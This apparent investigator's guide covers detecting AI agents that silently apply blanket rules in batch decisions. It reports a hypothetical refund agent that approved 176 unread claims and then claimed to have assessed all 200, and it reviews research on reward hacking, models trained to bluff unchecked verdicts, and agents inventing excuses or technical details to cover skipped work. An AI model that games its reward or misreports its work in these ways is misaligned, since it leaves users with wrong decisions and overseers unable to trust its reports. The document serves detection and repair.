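| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.535 | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.496 | 12.7% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.458 | 9.9% | 4.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.436 | 43.8% | 63.5% |

DeepSeek and Mistral changed about as many ratings when there was nothing left to react to, and Nemotron changed more. The comparison is imperfect because patients may be harder to rate consistently when the model doesn't know their age. Still, Nemotron had both the highest flip rate and the lowest agreement with nurses, as one would expect if its changes were noise.

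The direction of the flips is better evidence that a model reacts to sex, because random flips should go in each direction equally often. When only the sex changed, DeepSeek's flips made the female version less urgent 1.57 times as often as they did the male version. For Gemini, the ratio was 1.00.

Another problem with Gemini's rate of 19.2% is that the edited descriptions went through a different online service from the originals. On that second service, replacing the name with another of the same sex and race changed 18.5% of ratings, and removing the name and sex changed 18.0%. Swapping both the name and sex on the original service changed only 11.7%. The switch of service may therefore have caused some of the flips in all three higher figures. The repeat test couldn't reveal this because both its runs used the second service.

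### Anchoring on the chief complaint

A patient's *chief complaint* is the main reason for coming to hospital, such as chest pain. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested whether models look beyond it. They turned 425 hospital records into simulated conversations between a nurse and a patient, and two clinicians wrote another 50 conversations. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, received the index's rules and rated each patient five times during the conversation. The first rating came after four turns, which covered the chief complaint, and the last came at the end.

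Giving the models the full conversation instead of only the first four turns didn't improve their ratings. On the simulated conversations, κ_w ranged from 0.32 to 0.47 after four turns and from 0.33 to 0.46 at the end. Scores were higher on the clinicians' conversations but didn't clearly improve there either. Most ratings were level 2 or 3, and the models' ratings agreed with each other much more than with the reference ratings.

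The conversations contained the necessary facts. Three clinicians rated 50 of the simulated conversations, deciding for themselves when they had heard enough, and reached a κ_w of 0.89 to 0.94. The best model reached 0.295 under the same conditions. The smallest Gemma model scored 0.009, and that score alone would fit a constant rule. But the same model scored 0.34 on all 425 conversations when it had to give a rating at the end, so its ratings depended at least partly on the patient.

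If the models were following a surface rule based on the complaint, the rest of the conversation shouldn't matter. The researchers' other tests allow a check of that idea:

| What a complaint-only rule would predict | What happened |
|---|---|
| Without the opening turns, ratings at the end lose most of their agreement with the reference | κ_w fell by 0.01 to 0.09 |
| Deleting later turns makes no difference | κ_w at the end changed by about 0.02 at most |
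| Later turns don't affect the probability that the model gives to the true level | The probability fell as the conversation went on |
| A full written record gives no better ratings than the complaint | κ_w was 0.59 to 0.70 with the full record |

Only the second result fits the rule well, and it is weaker evidence than it looks. The deletions covered at most the first half of the later turns. Srirag and colleagues also report agreement with the reference, not how many ratings changed, and changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the agreement figure.

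The first result is hard to interpret because later turns often repeat or imply the complaint. Models asked to infer the complaint from those turns alone gave answers fairly close to the real one. A model could therefore still base its rating on the complaint without the opening.

The third and fourth results are clearer evidence against a complaint-only rule. In the four models whose probabilities the researchers could measure, the probability of the true level fell by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 between the first and last ratings, averaged on a logarithmic scale. The models were reacting to the later evidence, but in the wrong direction. They also gave much better ratings when the same patient's facts were presented as a written record.

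The models therefore seem to rely too heavily on the complaint and handle later evidence badly, but they don't seem to decide by the complaint alone. Some reliance on the complaint is correct, because the index's first two questions depend largely on it and the first vital signs. A more direct test would change a later fact enough to alter the correct answer while keeping the complaint the same.

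### Ranking people for scarce help

Some services rank people against each other instead of rating them one by one. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models repeatedly choose which of two people should have priority, for homelessness services and in emergency departments, and then combined the choices into a ranking.

They measured whether a model's choices fit together by counting *circular triads*, in which the model puts A above B, B above C, and C above A. If T is the number of circular triads and T_max the largest number possible, the *coefficient of consistency* is

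ζ = 1 − T / T_max.

They also compared the rankings from separate runs. Llama's choices contained the fewest contradictions, while Qwen's rankings were the most stable between runs.

A model that follows a surface rule can score perfectly on both measures. If it always gave priority to the older person, and no two people were the same age, its choices would contain no circular triads and every run would give the same ranking. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent.

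A model that always picks the first person in each pair is easier to detect, but only if the investigator randomises the order within each pair. About a quarter of all triads will then be circular by chance. In large groups, T_max is also close to a quarter of all triads, so ζ will be close to 0. If the person higher on the original list always comes first, the model's choices will reproduce the list, and ζ will be 1.

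### Why a default of exclusion looks accurate in literature screening

Researchers reviewing the literature often start with thousands of titles and abstracts, most of them irrelevant, so a rule that excludes every record can be highly accurate. Hida and colleagues compared Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 mini on five software-engineering reviews, in which between 2.9% and 53% of the records were relevant. In the first review, excluding all 1,812 records would have been 97% accurate.

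They scored the models with *F2*, which combines precision P (the share of included records that are relevant) with recall R (the share of relevant records that the model includes), and gives recall more weight:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

In one review, 160 of 1,527 records were relevant. The accuracy figures for the two models below follow from their published recall and F2 when they judged each record in a separate call:

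| Screener | Accuracy | Recall | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excludes everything | 89.5% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | about 92% | 37% | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | about 82% | 93% | 0.71 |

GPT-5 mini was the most accurate model but still missed nearly two-thirds of the relevant records. Llama found almost all of them but was less accurate than a screener that flags no records as relevant.

GPT-5 mini's results look more like exclusion by default than Llama's do, but they don't fit that pattern. The model included about 81 records, of which 59 were relevant, while a random selection of 81 would have contained eight or nine relevant records. It was distinguishing between records and applying a very strict standard, which is a serious fault in a screener but not a blanket rule.

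In another of the reviews, with 71 relevant records among 2,048, batching pushed Llama towards inclusion. The opposite might be expected, since exclusion is usually the right answer. When Llama judged the records in batches of 20 instead of one at a time, 101 records moved from exclude to include, only 29 of them correctly. Its F2 still rose from 0.37 to 0.46.

Of the decisions that changed, 29 improved and 85 got worse, so accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points even though F2 rose. The figures imply that Llama switched 13 relevant records from include to exclude. Overall, it therefore included 16 more relevant records and 72 more irrelevant ones. A review team might accept that, because it can remove irrelevant records later by reading the full papers, but it will never see a relevant record that the screener has dropped. Hida and colleagues are right, though, that the F2 score alone does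 not show how many individual decisions got worse.

Batching also made Llama include more records in the other three reviews where few were relevant. In the one review where about half were relevant, batching cut the share it included by 25 percentage points. If Llama had consistently defaulted to excluding records, the share would have fallen in all five reviews.

In batches, telling Llama the true share of relevant records, which might also have led it to rely on the base rate, changed none of its 6,642 decisions. The same information changed between 0.9% and 9.3% of GPT-5 mini's decisions, depending on the review, with no clear gain or loss in F2.

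### Screening 1,131 records in one file

Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) used much larger batches in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, a University of Würzburg study. They screened 1,131 records for a review of what people's gaze means in social situations. The task suits a test for surface rules because topic words are a poor guide to relevance. A paper can mention eye tracking without covering the social meaning of gaze.

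Seven model runs each screened all 1,131 records through ordinary chatbot websites. Some runs received the records in 12 files of up to 100, each in a new conversation, and others received them in a single spreadsheet. A reviewer then read the full text of 859 papers and judged 316 eligible.

| | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Gemini 3 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Records kept, separate files | 43.6% | 63.1% |
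| Records kept, all at once | 34.6% | 59.0% |
| Eligible records found, separate files | 82.6% | 77.2% |
| Eligible records found, all at once | 66.8% | 66.1% |
| Decisions that differed between the two | 17.5% | 37.6% |

Both models found fewer eligible records when they received all the records at once than when they received them in separate files. The comparison slightly favours the separate files, because those runs helped determine which papers the reviewer read in full. The count would therefore miss any eligible paper that only an all-at-once run kept.

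The researchers ran GPT-5.4 on the separate files twice with the same instructions, which gives a baseline for ordinary variation. The two runs differed on 94 records (8.3%), of which only the first run kept 39 and only the second kept 55. This difference was almost invisible in the totals, since one run found 261 eligible records and the other 262. But each run found some eligible records that the other missed, 29 in all.

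The all-at-once run differed from the first separate-file run about twice as often, mostly by dropping records that the separate-file run had kept. The published percentages imply that it dropped about 150 such records and kept about 48 that the separate-file run had dropped. Excluding records by default would shift the results in this direction, but so would applying a stricter standard.

Balanced accuracy helps to separate the two explanations. On the 859 papers that the reviewer read, it was about 73% for the separate files and 69% for the single spreadsheet. GPT-5.4 was therefore only slightly worse at telling eligible papers from ineligible ones with the spreadsheet, and much of the fall in recall came from keeping fewer records. If it had excluded a large part of the list without reading it, balanced accuracy would probably have fallen further.

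Gemini's all-at-once run looks worse. It kept 59% of the records and found 66% of the eligible ones, but keeping 59% at random would have found about 59% of them. Its decisions agreed only slightly more than chance with those it made on the separate files (kappa about 0.21, compared with about 0.64 for GPT-5.4). These results could reflect noise, a poor surface rule, or judgment on only part of the list. The single spreadsheet may not be the main cause of the poor results, because Gemini wasn't very selective with the separate files either and the researchers didn't repeat its runs.

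Smaller batches didn't always help. When GPT-5.4 screened ten records at a time and justified each decision, it found 79.7% of the eligible records, slightly fewer than with files of 100. This suggests that its recall starts to fall somewhere above 100 records. Fagerberg and colleagues found a similar limit of roughly 150 to 200 records for GPT-5 mini.

Figalová and colleagues do not describe how the models reached their decisions in the all-at-once runs. A chatbot that can run code could have filtered the spreadsheet by keyword, but they report no sign of this. GPT-5.4 spent about 46 minutes on the single spreadsheet, or 2.5 seconds per record, compared with 2.8 and 3.5 seconds in the two separate-file runs. A finished keyword filter would run in seconds, so the model seems to have done more than run one, although it could have spent much of the time designing and checking a filter.

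The researchers also avoid attributing the results to batch size, because the runs differed in other ways and a long spreadsheet may strain a model's attention or its output limit. They have published the records and the decisions from every run, so anyone could test whether a few keywords predict the all-at-once decisions by fitting a small decision tree to them.

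## Deciding whether the cause is reward hacking

The log records that the refund agent approved 176 claims without opening them, but not why. Reward hacking is one possible explanation, and whether it fits depends partly on which definition is used.

### A strict and a loose meaning

In the strict sense, reward hacking means earning a good score, either in training or in the task itself, in a way that defeats the purpose of scoring. A blanket rule qualifies if the agent learned it because default decisions earned reward in training, or if the task sets a target, such as clearing 200 claims in an hour, and the agent meets it by approving everything.

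The looser sense covers cutting corners in general. Bengio used it when he described reward hacking to Nolan as taking "the path of least resistance" despite the user's rules. Any silent blanket rule is reward hacking in this sense if the agent could have judged each case.

*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), a study of coding agents, distinguishes reward hacking from a merely rough solution. It counts an agent as reward hacking if the agent finds the expected answers in a test file and writes a program that returns them instead of computing them, or if it submits a plausible-looking guess without a real attempt at the problem. It doesn't count solutions that nobody can fully verify but that show no sign of being built around the tests. The refund agent's loop resembles the guess without a real attempt, because the agent approved 176 claims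 without reading them.

### How training can reward a default

Users rarely know which measures were used to train a model, but an example shows how one could favour a blanket rule. Suppose developers reward a model for accuracy on refund claims, 90% of which deserve approval. Approving every claim without reading it scores an average of 0.90 per claim. If careful reading gets 87 of every 90 good claims and 6 of every 10 bad ones right, it scores 0.93, only 0.03 more. If the developers also deduct 0.04 per claim for the extra text, careful reading scores 0.89, less than approving everything.

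Most of the training examples also reward the default, automatic approval, more than careful reading. On good claims, which make up nine in ten, the default earns 1 and careful reading earns 0.97. Careful reading earns more only on the bad claims. If the developers rewarded balanced accuracy instead, the default would earn 0.50 and careful reading 0.78.

In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge the steps of mathematical solutions, with a reward of 1 for matching a label and 0 otherwise. In one set of examples, 70.2% of the labels were "correct". They found that this kind of imbalance could make the judge degenerate, because it could score well by answering "correct" most of the time. They discarded enough "correct" examples to make the two labels equally common, and describe this step as essential for stable training. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances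 Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) also balanced the training batches for a text classifier, which they tested on tasks such as predicting whether a patient will return to hospital.

A default can persist in training even when judging each case would earn more. *Connect the Dots* (2026) analyses a simple mathematical learner that faces two situations, each with a different best action. The learner can use the evidence about which situation it is in, but it can also develop a general preference for one action. If a share ρ of the examples comes from the first situation, the initial push towards a general preference is proportional to

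ρ − (1 − ρ) = 2ρ − 1.

This is zero when the situations are equally common and 0.8 when one makes up 90% of the examples. The preference can outweigh the evidence for a long time, so the learner takes the common action in both situations.

Whether training reinforces a particular shortcut also depends on the grader. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted which shortcut a model would exploit first from its *exposure*:

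exposure = responses per training step × share that use the shortcut × share of those that the grader accepts

Suppose a model writes a default report 2% of the time and the grader accepts 90% of such reports. With 256 responses per step, the shortcut's exposure, meaning the expected number of times it is rewarded per step, is 256 × 0.02 × 0.90, or about 4.6. In all 12 of the main runs in which the model exploited its grader, the shortcut with the highest exposure appeared first. This happened only on hard problems, where an accepted shortcut was often the only response in its group to receive any reward.

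The shortcuts in these experiments were crude, such as answering with a single bracket, and the small model almost never produced them until the researchers added them to its training data. The results suggest how a lenient grader could reinforce a blanket rule, but the researchers didn't test such a rule.

### When only one verdict needs proof

Many checks are one-sided. A shop might investigate denials, because customers complain about them, and never look at approvals. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied what a model learns when its reward works this way. In one of their tasks, the model says whether a short Python function is correct:

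1. The verdict "correct" earns *b*, and nobody checks it.
2. The verdict "buggy" must come with a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. It earns *r* if a checker confirms the counterexample and nothing otherwise.
3. When the model attempts a counterexample for a buggy function, it succeeds with probability *p*.

On a buggy function, "correct" is a bluff that always earns *b*, while an honest attempt earns *pr* on average. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generates several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average. If *k* of *n* answers are bluffs, a bluff is expected to beat the average by

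b − [kb + (n − k)pr] / n = (n − k)(b − pr) / n.

When a group contains both kinds of answer, the sign of this depends only on *b* − *pr*, so training should favour honesty when *pr*/*b* is above 1 and bluffing when it is below 1.

Suppose *p* is 0.66, the starting success rate of one of their models, and both verdicts earn the same reward, so *r* = *b*. Then *pr*/*b* is 0.66. In a group of eight answers with four bluffs, each bluff beats the average by 4 × (*b* − 0.66*b*) / 8 = 0.17*b*, and each honest attempt falls short by the same amount on average. Training therefore pushes the model towards bluffing, even though it could prove the right answer two times out of three. Training pushes the other way only if *r* is more than *b*/0.66, or about 1.52*b*.

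The model with a success rate of 0.66 was solving logic puzzles, deciding whether a statement follows from a set of rules. The unchecked verdict was "derivable". Bottman and Oblomkov tested seven combinations of model and task, and no run with *pr*/*b* above 1 ended in collapse. They define collapse as giving the honest verdict on at most 20% of the cases where a bluff was possible. On these puzzles, a run at 0.80 did collapse. Even after collapsing, the puzzle models still answered "derivable" on at least 97.5% of the puzzles where that was right, so they were giving nearly every puzzle the same verdict, much as a constant rule would.

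The threshold isn't exact, because the model's success rate can rise during training. Honesty recovers if the model's attempts become good enough before bluffs replace them. At a ratio of 0.95, all four runs on an easier set of puzzles recovered to 68–85% honest. At 0.92 on the harder set, three runs fell to 4–15% and had recovered only to 20–47% when training ended. In a control condition, the reward for the honest verdict was random with the same starting average, so better attempts didn't increase it. Honesty collapsed in all nine control runs below the threshold.

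Cases where the unchecked verdict is right add to the pull. Rewarding a model for calling good functions correct also makes it likelier to say the same of buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov call this pull κ, and their fuller condition for a training step to favour honesty is

p̃r / b > 1 + κ,

where p̃ is the success rate, weighted towards cases on which the model still gives both verdicts. κ fades as the model settles the cases where the unchecked verdict is right, but early in training it can make even a run above the threshold dip towards bluffing. The formula implies a stronger initial pull when most cases deserve the unchecked verdict, as in a batch of mostly good refund claims. Their programming set was half correct and half buggy, so they didn't test this.

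Rewarding the checked verdict too heavily causes the opposite error, in which models fail to recognise correct functions. Before training, two programming models recognised 80% and 74% of correct functions. After training at a ratio of 2, they recognised 79% and 78%, but at a ratio of 3 they recognised only 45% and 52%. In another run, Bottman and Oblomkov trained one of these models on buggy functions alone, and within 30 steps it had stopped calling any correct function correct.

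They also tested whether the collapsed models had lost the ability to tell the cases apart. Before training, they fitted a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to separate derivable from underivable statements. They then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models on the easier puzzles. Given a random derivable statement and a random underivable one, the probe still ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time. The models therefore still represented which statements were derivable, which counts against inability as the explanation. But the probe's scores had shifted, and with its original cut-off it labelled 55% to 98% of the underivable statements derivable, as the models themselves now did.

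The experiments used small models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, on artificial or elementary tasks, and most of the measured thresholds rest on one or two runs at each end. Each prompt also contained only one item, so the experiments didn't test how a model handles a batch. They show that a one-sided reward can train a model to give nearly every case the same verdict, but not that any commercial agent acquired a blanket rule this way.

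### Other causes

**Pressure to be brief or cheap** can make an agent do less without anyone intending it. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that human graders favoured longer answers, so models learned to write more. Longer answers cost more, so developers then pushed models to be concise, and he says pushing too hard makes them quietly do less than the user asked. Bengio likewise said that developers train models to use little computing power, "for obvious economic reasons". Neither gave measurements. If an agent learned to skip claims because training penalised length, that would be reward hacking in the strict sense. An agent that cuts its work short to obey a word limit in its instructions is instead responding to conflicting instructions.

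Changes to a product can also make an unchanged model seem lazy. In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, published an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded that the tool had become lazy. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints that spring to three changes:

- From March 4 to April 7, Claude Code's default reasoning effort was medium instead of high.
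- From March 26 to April 10, a bug affected sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, so the model lost track of why it was doing things.
- From April 16 to 20, the instructions limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task required more detail. On one evaluation, scores fell by 3%.

The word limit resembles Singhal's explanation most closely, but it lasted only four days and can't explain the complaints that Anthropic began investigating in early March. The lower effort setting fits those dates better. Anthropic has an interest in not blaming its models, and it didn't measure how often the models skipped cases. Still, an investigator should record the product version, effort setting and standing instructions before blaming a model's training.

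**Limits of context and attention** could lead an agent to fall back on a default in a long batch. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) tested models on tasks they do well one item at a time. Performance fell slightly at about 20 to 100 items and collapsed above that. The number of items affected performance more than the total length of the text, so an agent might do poorly on a batch of 200 claims even if the batch fits easily in the context window.

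**A lopsided history** can also push an agent towards a default verdict. *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026) describes *majority-label bias*, a model's tendency to lean towards the most common answer among the examples in its prompt. An agent that has just approved 20 good claims has such a history, with no reward involved. A lopsided history is unlikely to explain a default that grows stronger through the batch, since Temkit found the influence of earlier verdicts was about the same after 50 exchanges as after 5.

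The agent may also be **unable to judge the cases**, or its **instructions may be unclear**. If the shop had asked only to "process these claims", the agent could reasonably have thought a script was acceptable.

### Greenblatt's argument and the replies

In his April 2026 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt argues that the main cause of incomplete and oversold work is how developers grade tasks that are hard to check. He calls the resulting tendency *apparent-success-seeking*. When the grader can't tell good work from work that only looks good, and the latter takes less effort, training reinforces the appearance of success. The tendency may then carry over into real use.

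A blanket rule fits this account, because a wrong approval in a list of 200 is hard to notice. Greenblatt's evidence comes mostly from using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks with little supervision. The hard parts that the agents skipped were typically difficult to check with a program. When an AI reviewer pointed out the gaps, the agents sometimes cited time constraints that didn't exist. Greenblatt calls the link to training a tentative guess and expects these problems to be less common in ordinary programming with a user closely involved.

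Greenblatt's observations also show that a learned habit is hard to distinguish from a context limit. Opus 4.5 often finished just before it ran out of context, while Opus 4.6 tended to stop at roughly 500,000 to 700,000 tokens, well short of its limit of a million. He suggests that training may have penalised long runs or cut them off. If so, the model learned to stop early because of the reward, even though the trigger is the amount of context it has used.

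He suspects the models are acting on a jumble of learned habits rather than pursuing a coherent hidden goal. In the replies to Redwood Research's post, an employee of an AI lab largely agreed, attributing the behaviour to simple heuristics and saying that current models generally admit mistakes when asked directly. Another commenter gave a counterexample from Claude Mythos Preview. When a user asked why a subtask was taking so long, the model invented technical details and said that checking on it would cause delay, although the subtask had never started. A later reply pointed out that Anthropic's examples came from various versions of the model, not necessarily the final one.

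Another person who replied went further than Greenblatt, arguing that the models may be doing their best to produce whatever training would have rewarded. An example from the owner of an AI security company gives this some support. When its models find no real vulnerability in a program, they tend to report trivial ones instead. A reward for finding problems would explain this better than laziness, since reporting nothing would take less work. The same habit could make an agent deny every claim instead of approving every one.

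### Tests that separate the causes

Four tests can narrow down the cause. The table gives the result that each cause would most likely produce, though none of these patterns is certain:

| Cause | Judges single cases well? | Does a larger budget restore judgment? | Does a clearer instruction? | What does it say when asked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit that training rewarded | Usually | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often admits the rule |
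| Pressure to be brief or cheap | Yes | Usually | If it lifts the limit | May mention the limit |
| Limits of context or attention | Yes | Only with smaller batches | Rarely | May not have noticed |
| Inability | No | Rarely | Rarely | May insist that it judged |
| Unclear instructions | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Describes the rule openly |

Inability does not explain the refund agent's behavior, because the same model denied 34 of the 40 bad claims when it saw each one alone. The other explanations remain possible.

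**A larger budget** can mean a higher effort setting, more room to write or more time. The log may show whether the agent was short of any of these. Suppose the instructions take 3,000 tokens, each claim takes 500, and the agent writes about 200 tokens of reasoning on each. When it started its loop after 24 claims, it had used about 20,000 tokens. Judging all 200 would have taken about 143,000, which fits in a 200,000-token context window, so the agent hadn't run out of room. The number of claims might still have strained its attention. The investigator can test that by splitting the batch into groups of 20 and giving each group to a fresh session.

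Greenblatt found that agents used a stated budget as an excuse to stop early, and he suggests setting it very high. The investigator should therefore also try a run that doesn't mention a budget.

**A clearer instruction** would forbid the agent from using scripts to decide claims. If the agent then judges each claim individually, the original wording may have been ambiguous. But strict wording can also suggest that someone will check the work, an impression the security company's owner creates deliberately to get better work from the models. To separate the two effects, the investigator can clarify the instruction in one run and, in another, keep the original wording but add that a person will review every decision. If the agent judges each claim individually only when told about the review, it probably understood the original instruction.

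**Asking the agent** what it did often produces an admission, as Greenblatt found, but this shows only that the model can recognise the rule when asked. Its account of its motives is weaker evidence. When Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 about its invented time constraints, it said it had been looking for an excuse to stop. He doubts that introspection made this answer much more informative than another AI's reading of the transcript. To check, the investigator can give the log to a fresh session and ask why the agent stopped judging case by case. If the answers match, the agent may simply have inferred its explanation from the log.

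None of these four tests identifies the measure that strict reward hacking requires. If the task states a measure, the investigator can change it between runs. For example, the shop could tell the agent in one run that it will be scored on claims cleared per hour, and in another on bad claims caught. If the blanket rule appears only in the first run, the agent was probably responding to the score. Developers can run the same comparison by changing the reward in training, but users who can't retrain the model usually can't show that training rewarded the rule.

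### Why the tests don't prove intent

An agent might approve claims without reading them because it expects nobody to notice, or because a long list triggers a habit from training. In either case, the agent could judge single claims well, improve when told that someone will check, and admit the rule when asked. The collapsed models in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments still represented the truth internally, but that doesn't show they chose to conceal it.

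Reasoning that the agent wrote before it started the loop would be better evidence, especially if the agent mentioned that nobody would check the approvals. Such evidence may be rare. Greenblatt found that the models typically decided to leave work undone without giving a reason in the transcript.

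## Combining the checks into a finding and repairing the batch

Running every check would take more time and computing than most batches justify. The investigator can start with the agent's output and log, and add new runs or reviewers only if it is still unclear whether the agent judged each case individually.

### The order of the checks

1. **Count the decisions and score any planted cases.** This takes minutes. A lopsided spread, a long run or several missed planted cases is a reason to look harder. A normal spread doesn't clear the agent, because random decisions can produce one.
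2. **Calculate coverage and read any script that wrote decisions.** If the agent decided many cases without receiving their content from any source, and didn't disclose it, the investigator can stop with a positive finding for those cases. If coverage is complete and nothing looked odd in step 1, a low-stakes batch needs no further work.
3. **Run about 50 of the cases alone, several times each.** If the model loses most of its clear denials in the batch, a default is likely, and step 5 can confirm it. If its decisions hardly change, the cases may be alike or the model may be unable to judge them.
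4. **Ask reviewers to decide the same 50 cases.** If they also approve nearly all of them, the lopsided spread probably came from the batch. If they deny many that the model approves even when it sees them alone, inability is more likely.
5. **Make decisive and irrelevant edits.** This costs the most, since reviewers must check every edit and the agent must work through three more batches. If most decisive edits change the decision and few irrelevant ones do, the finding is negative. If decisive edits change decisions on single cases but not in the batch, it is positive.

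Tests of the cause can wait, because the batch needs repair whatever the cause was.

CAISI warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating, so the two automated steps should cover every batch. The other three steps can be kept for suspicious batches, plus a few random ones because a surface rule can pass both automated steps.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Most common false alarm |
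|---|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions and long runs | A constant rule, or a default late in the batch | Random decisions and many surface rules | Cases that really are alike |
| Planted cases | Neglect of much of the batch | Neglect of a small part | A planted case that is ambiguous or too hard |
| Small decision tree | A rule based on a listed feature | A rule based on a feature nobody listed | A policy that makes the feature decisive |
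| Matching reasons to cases | Stock reasons | Good reasons added after the decision | Routine cases that deserve the same reason |
| Coverage | Decisions on unread cases | Cases the agent opened but didn't judge | Facts that reached the agent another way |
| Reading the scripts | Constants and keyword filters | Rules that the agent applied without a script | A loop that saves finished decisions |
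| Solo and batch runs | Ability that the agent didn't use in the batch | A default that also appears on single cases | Ordinary batch effects |
| Decisive and irrelevant edits | Any rule that ignores the edited facts | Neglect of facts that nobody edited | Edits that don't change the right decision |
| Comparing the report with the log | Undisclosed gaps | Cases the agent read but didn't judge | A disclosure in a separate file |

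### The verdict on the 200 refund claims

The shop asked for individual decisions, but the log shows that the agent approved 176 claims without reading them and then reported that it had assessed all 200. The decisive edits suggest that it wasn't getting the facts from outside the claim files, and its solo decisions show that it could judge the claims.

Together, these results support the finding that the decisions on 176 claims did not depend on the claims themselves, and that the report omitted this. The finding doesn't extend to the 24 claims the agent opened.

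The results don't show that the agent meant to deceive the shop. A habit from training could have produced the same loop and report. Smyth and colleagues avoid the question of intent by asking only whether an agent's final response claims an action or a level of completion that evidence in its context contradicts. The refund agent's report does, because the record of its 24 file reads was in its context when it said it had assessed every claim.

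### A batch that only looks suspicious

Suppose the shop later recalls a faulty kettle and gives an agent 200 claims for it. The agent approves 196 and uses the same reason, "recalled model, serial number in range", for 170 of them. If a fifth of the claims were bad, as in the earlier batch, the chance of four or fewer denials would be about one in a hundred trillion.

The log, however, shows that the agent opened all 200 claims and received the serial number and proof of purchase each time. When the model is given 50 of the claims, each in a separate session, it makes the same decision on 49. Reviewers deny one of the 50, which matches the agent's denial rate of 2%.

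The investigator then edits 30 approved claims. The decisive edits move the serial number outside the recalled range, replace the kettle with a product the shop never sold, or add a record of an earlier refund. The agent changes its decision on 28 of the 30 claims after a decisive edit. It changes one decision after an irrelevant edit, such as a different serial number within the range, and none on unedited copies.

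The finding is negative because the agent did not apply a blanket rule to most of the batch. The recall explains both the lopsided spread and the repeated reason. With 28 changes in 30, the true rate could be anywhere from 78% to 99%, so the agent may have neglected a few claims.

### Weighing the signals

When the evidence is less clear, Bayes' rule shows how far a signal should move the investigator's estimate. If R means that the batch contains a silent blanket rule and S is the signal,

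P(R | S) / P(not R | S) = [P(R) / P(not R)] × [P(S | R) / P(S | not R)].

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how often the signal appears with and without a blanket rule.

Suppose 10% of such batches contain a blanket rule, so the starting odds are 1 to 9. Suppose also that 60% of batches with a blanket rule have far too few denials, as do 10% of batches without one. The likelihood ratio is then 6, so finding far too few denials raises the odds to 6 to 9, a 40% probability that the batch contains a blanket rule.

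The investigator then notices a run of at least 50 approvals. This adds no evidence once the investigator knows the number of denials, so the probability stays at 40%. When an agent denies only 3 of 200 claims, at least one run of approvals must be 50 or longer, whether or not the agent judged each claim. Suppose such a run also appears in 60% of batches decided by a blanket rule and 10% of batches judged case by case. Multiplying the odds by another 6 would give 36 to 9, or 80%, but only by counting the same evidence twice.

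For two signals A and B, the correct combined ratio is

[P(A | R) / P(A | not R)] × [P(B | A, R) / P(B | A, not R)].

*Bayes' Theorem under Conditional Independence* (2020) explains that multiplying the separate ratios requires conditional independence. Among batches with a blanket rule, one signal must not make the other more or less likely, and the same must hold among batches without a blanket rule.

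The error can be large. *A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests* (2026) examines two ultrasound markers that often make the same mistakes. When the model allows for this, both markers are positive in 28.3% of people with the disease and 2.6% of those without it, a likelihood ratio of about 11. Treating the markers as independent gives 12.2% and 0.4%, a ratio of about 30. With a 10% prior, two positive results would imply a 55% chance of disease in the first analysis and 77% in the second.

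A crude product that treats the checks as independent may still help the shop decide which batches to examine first. *A Causal Bayesian Model for the Diagnosis of Appendicitis* (2013) cites simulations in which wrongly assuming that symptoms were independent left the ranking of diseases unchanged but made probabilities above 50% too high and those below 50% too low.

Later checks can greatly raise or lower the 40% probability of a blanket rule. Suppose that, among batches with too few denials, the log shows mostly unread claims in 70% of those with a blanket rule and 0.5% of those without. The first figure is 140 times the second, which raises the probability for the original refund batch to about 99%. For the kettle batch, suppose 28 or more changed decisions would occur in 2% of such batches with a blanket rule and 80% of those without. The probability then falls from 40% to under 2%.

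These rates are invented. The shop could estimate its own by running the checks on test batches, including some that it has told an agent to decide with a blanket rule. The 10% prior may also be too low for long, demanding batches. In 54.6% of all the runs in Smyth and colleagues' main experiment, the agent left at least one file unread and gave a misleading report, though that is a much broader failure than a blanket rule. With a prior of 50%, the shortage of denials alone would give a probability of 86%.

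### Repairing the batch

No published experiment appears to have tested a remedy for silent blanket rules, but researchers have tested remedies for related failures, such as skipped files and unsupported citations.

**The shop should treat the whole batch as undecided.** Of the agent's 197 approvals, 37 are wrong, and its output doesn't show which. The shop should hold the payments and start a new session that can't see the old decisions. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) gave models the human assessors' scores for 98 pieces of health research. When a supplied score corrected a model's own, the evidence in the model's review tended to change too, though the models didn't simply copy the scores. An agent that sees an earlier "approve" might likewise look for reasons to approve.

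**The shop can judge the cases singly or in small groups.** Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous cases singly, and small groups may not be cheaper. At the earlier prices, judging all 200 claims singly with cached instructions costs the equivalent of 160,000 input tokens. Groups of five cost 220,000 without caching and 112,000 with it. If the shop prefers groups, it can first judge a sample singly for comparison, as Hida and colleagues advise.

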